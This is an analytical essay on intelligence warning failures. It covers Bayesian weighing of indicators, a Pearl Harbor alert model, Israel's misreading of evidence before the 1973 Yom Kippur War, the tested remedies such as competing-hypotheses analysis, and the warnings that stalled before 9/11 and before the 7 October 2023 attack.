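Suppose the service also watches hospitals near the border, which sometimes empty their beds before a war. This indicator has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the radio traffic, and both give an alert in the same week. If the two indicators are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 18 × 18, or 324. The odds of attack become 324 to 999, and the probability rises to about 24 per cent.

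Independence here means that busy radios do not make empty hospitals more likely, either within an ordinary week or within an attack week. If the second report instead came from an allied service that had used the same radio intercepts, it would appear whenever the first report did, whether or not an attack was coming. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so the probability of an attack would stay at 1.8 per cent. An analyst who mistook it for independent confirmation would overestimate that probability about fourteenfold.

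Real indicators often fall somewhere between these extremes. A large exercise could both increase radio traffic and empty the hospitals as part of the rehearsal. Suppose that when radios are busy, hospitals are also empty in half of ordinary weeks and 95 per cent of attack weeks. The second indicator then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, and the two together give a 3.3 per cent probability of attack. To estimate these rates, analysts need to know where each report came from and what else could have caused it, so secrecy about sources can distort an estimate even when every report is true.

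### Warning now or waiting

A second report is worth waiting for if it could change the decision and would still leave time to act. If the radio alert comes first and the hospitals then stay full, the probability of attack drops to about 0.2 per cent and the government can stand down. A government that always waited for both indicators would respond in 81 per cent of attack weeks and only 0.25 per cent of ordinary ones. If the later response worked just as well, its net benefit would be about 7,850 times C, nearly double what it would get by responding to every radio alert. Waiting would be the worse policy if a delayed response averted less than about 53 per cent of what an immediate one would. Copple argues that planners who count on unambiguous warning give themselves a false sense of security.

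Intelligence analysts have experimented with Bayes' rule since the late 1960s, but the early methods were static and did not suit warning, according to Blum's dissertation, *Probabilistic models for warning of national security crises* (2012). In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), Blum and Paté-Cornell describe a model for deciding every 12 hours whether to alert or wait, and try it on Pearl Harbor.

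Blum and Paté-Cornell's imaginary analyst works for the US Navy from 27 November 1941, and does not know where Japan's aircraft carriers are or which of six places they will attack. The model divides the Pacific into triangles and keeps a running probability that the carriers are in each one. Every 12 hours the analyst learns only that the carriers are still silent on the radio. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that silence was equally likely whether the carriers were crossing the open ocean or in home waters, where naval intelligence placed them. They assume it was much less likely if the carriers were near Japan's island bases in the central Pacific. Continued silence therefore slightly raises the probability that the carriers are on their way to Hawaii.

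The model then compares the expected loss from issuing an alert now with that from issuing one later. Waiting has some value, because American commanders wanted to delay fighting until reinforcements reached the Philippines. But an alert for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, is useless if it comes less than two days before the attack.

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an alert for Oahu is justified on 2 December, five days before the real attack. Yet the model gives Manila Bay a much higher probability of being the target, and even on 5 December it puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days at only about half a per cent. The alert is still justified because Blum and Paté-Cornell set its cost at 0.00001 of the cost of an unwarned strike on Oahu, so the probability of an attack only has to exceed about 1 in 100,000.

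They found no documents recording how American leaders weighed the harm of an alert against that of a strike, so they based the figures on their own sense of history, and they report that the result depends heavily on those figures. If an alert had been a hundredth as damaging as the strike, a half-per-cent chance of attack would not have justified one. They also assume that the carriers would certainly attack somewhere eventually, so an alert could be premature but never wholly false. Their model omits the possibility that false alarms weaken the response to later warnings.

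The model also cannot test whether its starting probabilities are right. Blum and Paté-Cornell set these at about 10 per cent for Oahu and 86 per cent for Manila Bay, based on their reading of the officials' papers, and ten days of radio silence did not overturn that ranking. The model does show that an analyst who thought an attack on Pearl Harbor unlikely could still have had good reason to recommend precautions there, if the burden of taking them was small enough. It does not show that better reasoning would have revealed the target.

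### Where the mathematics breaks down

The worked example assumes that the neighbour attacks once in 19 years, but few pairs of countries have fought often enough for anyone to know this rate. With the same alert and the same costs, responding is right only if attacks come more often than about once in 35 years. A country that has fought this neighbour once cannot tell from its own history whether attacks are that frequent. It could count the wars of similar countries instead, but analysts would disagree about which countries are similar.

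Friedman argues in *War and Chance* that analysts can estimate probabilities in international politics coherently and meaningfully, though some people consider them too subjective to be useful. He also argues that sound choices sometimes require such estimates. The threshold formula supports this second point, because a government that declines to mobilise is acting as if the probability were below its threshold, whether or not anyone has written down a number.

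The costs are just as open to dispute. A finance minister may think that mobilisation would avert 40 times what it costs, while a general puts the figure at 200. The minister's threshold is then 2.4 per cent and the general's is 0.5 per cent. If both put the probability at 1.8 per cent, the general would mobilise and the minister would not. More intelligence about the neighbour's radio traffic would not settle how much a lost city is worth, so an analyst who has to decide when to alert them must know whose estimate of the costs to use.

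An adversary, unlike a disease, can also deliberately change the hit and false-alarm rates. Gat notes that the Soviet Union presented its build-up against Czechoslovakia in 1968 as an exercise. If the neighbour in the example held exercises so often that its radio traffic passed the set level in 20 per cent of ordinary weeks, the probability of attack after an alert would fall from 1.8 to 0.45 per cent, too low to justify a response.

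Past cases can mislead for a related reason, since they include only the attacks that somebody decided to launch. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), which contains McClelland's chapter, recommends game theory partly because it can show how this selection distorts historical patterns. Suppose the warning paradox always held, and the neighbour called off its attack whenever the government responded to an alert. Over the 100,000 weeks, there would be 5,085 alerts, none followed by an attack, and 10 attacks without an alert. The service's measured hit rate would be zero even though its alerts had prevented 90 attacks.

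## Fixed beliefs and the Yom Kippur War

To revise the probability of an attack using Bayes' rule, an analyst must first judge how likely a report would be if no attack were coming. He bases that judgement on what he already believes about the enemy. If he is sure that a neighbour's army is on manoeuvres, he expects to see a column of bridging equipment, so seeing one doesn't change his estimate. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence read several weeks of alarming reports this way and rated war improbable until less than ten hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

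### The Concept

Israelis came to call the belief behind these readings "the Concept". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, described its two parts. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The Concept therefore implied that Israel had little to fear from either country as long as Egypt lacked the aircraft.

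This was a sensible view when Israelis formed it. In 1967 their air force had destroyed Egypt's on the ground, and an army crossing the Sinai desert without air cover would have been easy to bomb. They also had an excellent source for it. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser, was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, he handed over Egypt's order of battle and its war plans. He also reported that President Sadat would wait for long-range bombers and for Scud missiles, which could threaten Tel Aviv and so deter Israeli raids on Cairo. The belief then survived several tests, most recently in May 1973, when military intelligence rightly predicted that an Egyptian mobilisation would not end in war.

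By then the premise was out of date. During 1972 Sadat had settled on a smaller war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of Sinai and force a negotiation. Anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian bank could protect an advance of about five miles, so he no longer needed the bombers. Brookings recounts that Marwan told the Mossad of this change after April 1973, though Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, later denied learning of it. Scuds reached Egypt in August but were not yet operational in October, and the original conditions were still unmet when the war began.

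In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, the historian Avi Shlaim (1976) classes the mistake with expectations that were once realistic but that nobody revised when the adversary changed his mind. He does not put it down to stupidity or wishful thinking.

A second belief, that the army would have enough warning to mobilise, made the first more dangerous. About 80 per cent of the Israeli army were reservists, who needed at least two days to mobilise. In 1972 military intelligence had assured the army in writing that it could expect five or six days' notice. The army therefore had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular troops alone, and its commanders thought they could safely wait for better evidence.

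### The evidence and its innocent explanations

On 24 September the general commanding Israel's northern front told the General Staff that Syrian armour and anti-aircraft missiles were massing opposite the Golan Heights on an unprecedented scale. By early October air photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the line, compared with 250 in May, and 31 missile batteries, up from two. Military intelligence thought that Syria was afraid and that its army might be preparing for another Israeli attack, because Israeli pilots had shot down 13 Syrian fighters on 13 September.

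King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv on 25 September to warn the prime minister, Golda Meir. He said that a very sensitive source had told him the Syrian army was already in position to attack, and that he thought Egypt would cooperate. He gave no date. Zeira and his head of research, Aryeh Shalev, considered the warning vague and probably guesswork. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk and had listened to the conversation, told Shalev that the warning meant war with both countries, but Shalev called him an alarmist.

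On 1 October, as part of a deception plan, Egypt began what its newspapers described as a week-long exercise along the canal. Reservists reported for duty, officers cancelled leave and ammunition moved to the front. Copple writes that Egypt had held such exercises every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts had a ready explanation for the activity. Lookouts could also see preparations that were harder to explain. The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment* describes Egyptian soldiers building descents to the water for rubber boats at dozens of points. The commander of the only Israeli armoured division in Sinai thought this looked like war.

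Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, also argued in two papers, written on 1 and 3 October, that the exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior left the argument out of the command's reports, and it did not reach Zeira before the war.

Meir met her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and other advisers on 3 October. Shalev told them that war was unlikely because Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, and he reminded her that his service had been right in May. Nobody present disagreed, according to the extracts from the Commission's report in *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974). Meir thanked Shalev for calming her down.

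During the night of 4 October, Soviet aircraft began to fly the families of Soviet advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Zeira had no good explanation for this and called it the most serious item, since Moscow had no reason to evacuate anyone because of an exercise. Israel also intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviets expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Yet a 43-paragraph appraisal on 5 October still concluded that the probability of war was low.

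Zeira could also have checked the Concept with listening devices that Israel had planted on the Egyptian side of the canal. Since a mishap that summer, only he could order their use. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war* reports the testimony of Menachem Digli, who ran collection for military intelligence, that two or three times a day that week he asked to use them and Zeira kept refusing. Switching them on risked discovery, and Zeira told the Commission that he reserved them for "a situation of uncertainty". Apart from two short periods he had felt none, so his confidence in the Concept kept him from testing it.

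On the morning of 5 October, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," said Zeira. Dayan took this as a sign of peace because he believed that the listening devices had been running all week. They were switched off, so the silence was equally likely in peace and war and had no value as evidence.

Marwan had already sent the code word for war in the early hours of that day. The head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, flew to London to meet him and telephoned Israel at about 3.40 the next morning. The report that followed, which the Israel State Archives publish as *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, put the chance of an attack that day at 99 per cent. Marwan held back one per cent because Sadat could still change his mind. Zeira passed the warning on as highly valuable, but remarked that this agent had predicted wars before that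 never came. Dayan opposed a general mobilisation on the word of one source, and Meir overruled him shortly after nine. The army took Marwan's phrase "towards evening" to mean 6 p.m., but the attack began at 2 p.m.

### How separate explanations lose the combined weight

Most of the innocent explanations were plausible. An analyst can judge each report fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion if he returns to his original belief before reading the next one.

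Suppose he starts with odds of 1 to 999 for war in a given week. Suppose also that Hussein's warning is four times as likely before a war as in an ordinary week, the Syrian build-up five times, the Egyptian exercise twice and the Soviet evacuation 20 times. These figures are invented for illustration. No item alone raises the probability above 2 per cent. If he explains away each item and resets the odds before considering the next, he will call war improbable every time. If he carries the updated odds forward and the items are independent, the ratios multiply to 800. The odds become 800 to 999, a probability of about 44 per cent.

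The items were not wholly independent, because the king's warning was partly about the same Syrian tanks that Israeli aircraft had photographed. If his warning added nothing to the photographs, the combined ratio falls to 200 and the probability to 17 per cent. That probability would still have been ample reason to call up some reservists, given the damage a surprise attack could do.

The innocent explanation also required a coincidence. Egypt had to be holding an exercise at the same time that Syria feared an Israeli attack and the Soviet Union was removing families from both countries for some third reason. A joint attack explained all the activity in both countries. Analysts who assessed Egypt and Syria separately had little chance to notice the coincidence.

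Military intelligence also read too much into the outcome in May. It had predicted no war and there was none, which was some evidence for its judgement. But Egypt would also have stayed quiet in May if it had already decided on war for October. Much of the Egyptian artillery and bridging equipment remained near the canal when the spring exercise ended, which was evidence against the Concept. Shalev still counted the episode as a success for it.

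### The Agranat Commission and the problem of hindsight

The Agranat Commission heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*, and published its first findings in April 1974. It gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: an obstinate attachment to the Concept, Zeira's unfounded promise of timely warning, and the misreading of the many reports that arrived in the final days. It recommended removing Zeira and Shalev and dismissing the chief of staff, David Elazar, who it believed should have asked for a partial mobilisation at the start of the week.

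The commissioners cleared Dayan, reasoning that a reasonable minister need not order more than his generals advised, and praised Meir for mobilising on the morning of the attack. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1974) predicted that critics would accuse the commissioners of scapegoating the soldiers. The public was also dissatisfied, and Meir soon resigned.

Shlaim finds the Commission's account of rigid thinking convincing but thinks its members judged partly with hindsight. They focused on the reports that turned out to signal the attack and gave too little weight to the many contrary signs, some accidental and others planted by the Arabs. Syrian tanks, for example, were dug in as if for defense.

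His criticism is strong against any suggestion that analysts should have *known* war was coming, but much weaker against the Commission's other complaints. Zeira could have switched on the devices, and Elazar could have asked for some reservists, without either of them expecting war. The Commission itself thought Elazar should have recommended an extensive call-up on 5 October even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The number of Syrian tanks was already known before the war.

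It is also unclear how firmly everyone held the Concept. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, uses the Commission's declassified papers to show that Dayan was already worried in late September about a limited Syrian attack on the Golan, regardless of the balance of air power. He sent some tanks there. In Ben-Zvi's view, Israeli leaders revised their opinion of Arab intentions but made the deeper mistake of not revising their opinion of how well Arab armies could fight. If so, even a correct estimate of Sadat's intentions might have led to less preparation than one would suppose, because Israeli leaders would still have expected to stop him easily.

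### Human nature or particular officers

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that people fit new information into the theories they already hold. He thought they could hardly do otherwise, since even a scientist does not give up a well-supported theory after one odd reading. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, applied similar findings to his own profession in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), warning that analysts settle on a conclusion because they have found evidence for it, then keep believing it after that evidence is discredited. On this view, almost anyone in Zeira's position might have made the same mistake.

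The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on the individuals in charge. *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), which he wrote with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, applies to 1973 the idea that people differ in how much they want a definite answer and dislike ambiguity. He also accuses Zeira of misconduct, arguing in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* that Zeira knew his superiors believed the devices were on and deliberately let them go on believing it. Elazar said after the war that he had asked about all the sources and received a false answer.

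Zeira disputes this. He says he has a document showing that the devices ran for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday 5 October, and that the operator heard nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis has seen a telegram that he thinks supports Zeira's account. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, says they were on only for a technical check, which ended before Dayan asked his question. Kipnis adds that the Egyptians sent the final order on paper, so it would never have passed along the lines.

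The listening devices probably would not have revealed the attack, but they mattered because Dayan and Elazar thought they were on and took the lack of any warning from them as reassurance. If Zeira had told them the devices were off, they would have lost that false reassurance and might have ordered him to turn the devices on or called up troops as a precaution.

We can test the two explanations by looking at other people who had the same evidence. The CIA's estimates also played down the danger, but this is weak support for Jervis because the Americans relied heavily on Israel's assessment. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defence, recalled their attitude as "the Israelis know best". Within Israeli intelligence, Keniezer and Siman-Tov reached the right conclusion from part of the same material. Digli did not expect war but still wanted the devices turned on. Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded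 the signals intelligence unit, wanted to call up reservists to help establish whether the exercise was real. According to Ben-Porat's testimony, reported in Cohen (2014), Zeira refused, saying that intelligence officers should keep the country calm and not alarm the public or disrupt the economy.

Ordinary psychology seems enough to explain why Zeira and Shalev believed in the Concept, as did their prime minister and much of the public, but not why Zeira turned down every proposal to check it. He did that because of his temperament and how he understood his job. A different officer could have shared the belief and still approved Digli's request.

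### Whether the remedies work

The Commission blamed the structure of Israeli intelligence as well as individuals. Only military intelligence produced national estimates, so Meir had nobody else to ask. The Commission recommended creating research staffs in the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry and appointing an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Brookings is sceptical of this remedy, since less than a decade later Israel went to war in Lebanon on another shared assumption, that most Lebanese would welcome its army. Agencies can check one another only if they start from different premises. Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott also doubt that reorganisation can end such failures, according to a roundtable on their work by ISSF, a forum for security scholars.

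Shlaim describes a proposal by the psychologist Joseph de Rivera for a standing group that always argues against the prevailing view. Its members should be competent insiders whom leaders trust, with regular access and the authority to make leaders state their assumptions. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate department after the war. However, someone whose job is to disagree will do so even when there is no threat. The fact that he dissents is therefore no more informative than the red parrot's daily prediction of war, and busy officials learn to discount it. His arguments may still be good, but they help only if someone reads them. Keniezer's dissent was more informative because he was a specialist who had no duty to object.

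Heuer's remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence *against* it. In October 1973 this would at least have put the Soviet evacuation and the Syrian tanks in the same table, and the evacuation would have counted as evidence against the explanation that this was an exercise.

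However, ACH ignores supporting evidence when it scores explanations, which can produce odd results. Suppose four items strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it, while a rival has almost no support and one mild contradiction. ACH favours the rival. The method also doesn't require analysts to consider base rates. Analysts must still judge how each item bears on each explanation, and one who believed in the Concept could mark the evacuation as neutral.

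American and British intelligence agencies adopted the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with little testing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, describe one of the few controlled experiments with working analysts. The researchers randomly assigned fifty British analysts either to train in ACH and use it or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (from 5 to 45 per cent) and how common each of 12 traits was in every tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities and compare them with the analysts' judgements.

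The analysts who used ACH were no more accurate than the others, and by one measure slightly less so. Their probabilities were also inconsistent more often, for instance adding up to more than 100 per cent, and they made less use of the tribes' population shares. However, four in five of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table unprompted, and most of the trained ones ignored the instruction to count only contrary evidence. The trial is therefore better evidence about ACH training as agencies deliver it than about the method when followed exactly.

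Other tests of ACH were no more favorable. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH did not look for exonerating evidence any more than students who had only read about bias, and both groups already looked for it more than for incriminating evidence. An earlier experiment found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but not in analysts.

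Analysts may need Heuer's remedy less than he supposed. When 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked through puzzles with two explanations and 12 items of evidence, about two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. But they had no stake in the answer, whereas Shalev had spent six years building up an estimate that the government relied on. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, add that earlier tests gave participants numerical evidence they could take as perfectly accurate, which no analyst had in 1973.

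Shlaim recommends a simpler safeguard that fits the Israeli failure better. Analysts should write down the assumptions behind a forecast so that they notice when a new report contradicts one. For the Concept, they would have written that Sadat was waiting for bombers and Scuds, and that the main evidence was Marwan's reports. When Marwan later reported that Sadat had stopped waiting, they would have had to cross out that assumption or explain why they believed his older reports over the newer one.

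## Warnings that stalled inside organisations

Lieutenant Siman-Tov's superior did not pass on his warning in 1973, so it never reached Zeira. Warnings stalled similarly inside American agencies in 2001 and the Israeli army in 2023. In both cases other warnings got through and changed nothing, so poor communication cannot be the whole explanation.

### Before 11 September 2001

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flying schools. He suggested that the bureau list the schools and seek visa information on their applicants. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the 11 September attacks. The New York office also received the memo but took no action.

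In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future 11 September hijackers, to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he held an American visa. In March it learned that another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Both men had lived in San Diego under their own names, but nobody put either on the watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI then assigned the search for Mihdhar to a single agent as a routine matter, and the agent had not found him by 11 September.

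One warning did reach President Bush, in a briefing on 6 August 2001 headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned possible preparations for hijackings but gave no date or target. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that, before 11 September, Bush and his senior advisers again discussed a possible attack inside the country.

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart blames the design of the agencies. She argues that the CIA and FBI took shape during the Cold War and did not adapt to terrorism in the decade after it ended. The CIA had never done much to keep suspected terrorists out of the country, so its officers were not in the habit of putting names on a watchlist. The FBI rewarded agents for solving cases, but the Phoenix memo contained a theory and identified nobody to arrest. Zegart counts 340 recommendations for intelligence reform between 1991 and 2001,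 of which the government fully carried out only 35. In her view, agencies resist change, politicians gain little by forcing it on them, and no single authority controls them all.

The main objection to Zegart's explanation is that a list of neglected reforms doesn't show that any of them would have stopped the hijackers. Dahl's point about the lack of precise intelligence also counts against her explanation. The Commission did not believe that prompt action on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, but it thought that detaining Mihdhar and Hazmi could have derailed it. Zegart's explanation is therefore strongest for those two men, since one agency had their names and another had the power to look for them. It is weaker for the memo, and weaker still for the August briefing, which the organisation delivered as intended.

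### The plan called Jericho Wall

Hanauer and Connell (2024) contrast the two attacks in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. They write that American agencies failed to "connect the dots" before 11 September, whereas Israeli leaders were unwilling to see connections that their analysts had already made. Their account of Israel is right about some officers, but the country's most senior soldier never saw the central document.

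The evidence about 7 October is uneven. In early 2025, Israel's army and its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, published findings from their own inquiries. Much of the rest comes from journalists, some of whom have reported testimony to a panel led by Roni Numa, a retired general. The army had asked him to examine how it handled the Hamas plan. The testimony is useful, but the officers who gave it had reputations to protect.

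The army's inquiry used documents from Gaza and the interrogation of prisoners. According to *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025), the inquiry found that Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel. Yahya Sinwar developed the idea after he became the group's leader in Gaza in 2017. He planned for Hamas fighters to surprise the Gaza Division, the Israeli force around the territory, and take hostages. Israeli intelligence obtained an outline of the plan in 2018 and a more detailed version in 2022, and later called it "Jericho Wall". The Shin Bet's published summary confirms both dates.

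Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* describes what happened to the document inside the army, largely from testimony to Numa's panel. Most senior officers who discussed it thought it showed what kind of force Hamas wanted to build, not what Hamas was about to do. The worst case Southern Command had prepared for was several dozen fighters crossing the border at six to eight points. Jericho Wall described a far larger attack, and on 7 October thousands of people crossed. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 and ordered no reinforcements. That November, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave one page to a large attack above ground, and called it a "raid" instead of an invasion.

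Herzi Halevi became chief of staff in January 2023. He had previously headed Military Intelligence and Southern Command, but he says nobody told him of the plan until late October, after the war had begun. No officer mentioned it when he first visited Southern Command as chief of staff.

Some senior officers who did read the detailed version had not heard of the 2018 outline, so they did not know that the enemy had kept and improved the plan for four years. That history would have made the plan harder to dismiss as a daydream. People familiar with the panel's discussions told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops had it known about the outline. That may be true, but commanders have an obvious reason to say so now.

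Accounts differ on what the politicians knew. Ynetnews reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned of the plan in 2018, while Israel's Channel 12 television reported that the detailed document never reached him or his defence minister. Both accounts can be true, since they concern different versions of the plan. Egypt reportedly warned Israel of "something big" shortly before the attack, but this is also disputed. An American congressman confirmed the warning and Israel's national security adviser denied it, while officials told the *Financial Times* that Egypt had voiced only a general concern that Gaza might explode.

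### The sergeant and the border observers

In July 2023 a noncommissioned officer known in Israeli accounts as "V" warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely followed the Jericho Wall plan. She served in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch of Military Intelligence. She argued that Hamas was training to carry out the plan, and that its forces would know what to do when the order came. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." In late September or early October she wrote again to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others. Hanauer and Connell quote her email: "It is no longer a plan only on paper."

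Press reports differ on how far her warnings went. In one account, they led to a meeting, after which the Gaza Division prepared a paper warning that Hamas was planning a large invasion and meant to take up to 250 hostages. Yet the division's intelligence officer is widely thought to have firmly rejected the scenario, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. Amos Malka, a former head of Military Intelligence, says her warnings never reached the top of that service or the government.

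V. did not know when Hamas might attack, and an army can rehearse a plan for years without using it. Her warning was strategic, and the appropriate response was a stronger garrison. Her superiors could have accepted that Hamas was learning how to attack even if they doubted it would do so soon.

The border observers, mostly young women soldiers who watched camera screens covering the fence, had another part of the evidence. They reported that Palestinians were digging holes and planting explosives along the fence. Hamas killed many of the observers on 7 October. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy in Military Intelligence that stifled dissent, especially from women. Others have also alleged sexism, but this is hard to test because rank, sex and the content of the message all counted against the observers at once. Officers may also have been reluctant to pass on another alarm because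 no attack had followed one earlier in 2023.

It is also unclear how many people warned of an invasion. Hanauer and Connell write of numerous junior analysts and observers, whereas witnesses told Numa's panel that only two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers insisted the plan was usable. Bar-Joseph's view is closer to the second account. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, quotes him as saying that in 1973 many people inside Military Intelligence warned of danger and its chief ignored them, while in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. The two accounts may refer to different groups. Many soldiers saw digging, drills or explosives, but far fewer connected these with Jericho Wall and concluded that Hamas could invade. If so, a better channel to the top would have carried many separate observations but only a handful of clear warnings.

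### The night of 6 to 7 October

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the army's inquiry counted five warning signs from that night, including mobile phone SIM cards being switched on in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) gives the Shin Bet's own timeline.

| Time | What happened | How officials interpreted it | Basis |
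|---|---|---|---|
| From the evening of 5 October | 45 SIM cards gradually came on in Gaza | A similar number had come on at the same time in 2022 | Shin Bet inquiry |
| 6 October | The border was unusually quiet after weeks of Friday riots | Tension had eased | Army inquiry |
| Night of 6 October | Hamas's rocket units made suspicious movements | Hamas feared that Israel would assassinate its leaders | Army inquiry |
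| 1 a.m. | The Shin Bet reported emergency preparations by Hamas, along with signs of restraint | Hamas did not want to escalate | Shin Bet inquiry |
| 3.03 a.m. | The Shin Bet told other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating phone networks | This "could point to Hamas offensive activity" | Shin Bet inquiry |
| 4.30 a.m. | The head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a small team went south | Hamas might attempt an infiltration | Shin Bet inquiry |
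| 6.15 a.m. | The prime minister's military secretary received a briefing | The situation was still ambiguous | Press reports |

Hamas attacked at about 6.30.

The explanation for the SIM cards relied on a reasonable but misleading comparison. The activation in 2022 showed that cards could come on without an attack, but officers needed to know how often this happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that Hamas attacks in force once in ten years, and that this many cards come on before nine in ten attacks and on one ordinary night in 100. Seeing the cards come on would then raise the probability of an attack that night from about 0.03 per cent to 2.4 per cent. An officer who knew that Hamas was rehearsing an invasion might have started with a probability five times as high, which the cards would have raised to about 11 per cent. Either probability would justify a response that costs one-hundredth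 of the losses it would prevent if an attack came.

Jericho Wall therefore mattered on the last night even though it gave no date for an attack. Halevi had to judge the cards without knowing that the army held an invasion plan or that a sergeant believed Hamas was practising it. V.'s strategic warning would have made the tactical evidence more alarming, but it had stalled months earlier.

Many army officers also saw only some of the signs that night, partly because Unit 8200 feared that visible preparations would show Hamas what it could intercept. Halevi and the heads of Southern Command and operations did most of the assessing. Nobody briefed the air force commander. Aharon Haliva, the head of Military Intelligence, received an update but did not join the discussion. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance in the morning. The commanders decided against raising the alert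 for the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division, and Hamas killed 157 of them the next day.

The inquiry found that the army could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources, and that a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. The first finding is easier to accept, since Halevi could have recalled the battalion commanders from weekend leave without mentioning SIM cards. The second is doubtful, because most of the people who would have assembled the signs already shared the same explanations for them. Haliva reportedly said afterwards that if he had taken part, he would have thought the activity was a drill and that it could wait until morning.

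Even combined, Israel's intelligence would have been incomplete. Unit 8200's policy was to track Hamas's senior leaders and not actively follow junior commanders, so it missed the briefings that spread from dozens of men on Friday afternoon to thousands overnight. The Shin Bet had few agents in Gaza after Hamas uncovered a botched Israeli operation there in 2018. The contrarians have a reasonable argument here, but the army already had enough evidence to justify precautions.

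### Why built-in dissent did not help

Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate department after 1973. The department still existed in 2023, as did a procedure called "Different Opinion" that let staff of any rank send dissenting views to their superiors. Yet the army's inquiry found that over many years nobody had challenged the assessment of Hamas or discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

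In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams to question its assumptions. It asked them to re-examine the riots along the fence and the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. According to Ynetnews, the teams reported at the end of September 2023 and largely agreed that Sinwar was a pragmatist who did not want to escalate. They had until November to submit further conclusions.

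A red team can challenge how colleagues interpret evidence, but it usually has to work from the same evidence. In September 2023 that evidence included little about Hamas's junior ranks and was influenced by the group's apparent restraint, some of which may have been deception. Agreement between the red teams and the main analysts was therefore weak confirmation, much like a second report based on the same intercepts. The agreement may even have done harm by making it look as if an old assumption had been tested again.

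The devil's advocate department seems to have done better at passing its warnings on. Channel 12 reported in January 2024 that the department's head had warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He says two of his papers went to decision-makers throughout the army and government. If he is right, they received his warnings but were not persuaded. The evidence for this is a press report and his own account. He apparently argued from broad changes in the strategic situation, without evidence of a particular operation, which made his papers easy to discount, as an appointed dissenter's often are.

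V., by contrast, could point to a specific exercise that matched a specific plan, but she was a sergeant writing to officers who had already made up their minds. The army gave its appointed dissenter access to senior readers, while V., the specialist with the best evidence, had to argue with her superiors by email. Asking the red teams to start with her evidence would have been an easy way to get it to those senior readers.

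### What the inquiries have settled

The army and the Shin Bet agree that Israel had the plan and misjudged it. Those findings are credible because both agencies admitted failures that embarrassed them. The agencies are less reliable on blame. The Shin Bet also faulted the government for letting Qatari money into Gaza to maintain calm. It says Hamas diverted some of the money to its forces, but Qatar denies that its aid went to Hamas. Netanyahu's office replied that the head of the Shin Bet should have woken the prime minister that night.

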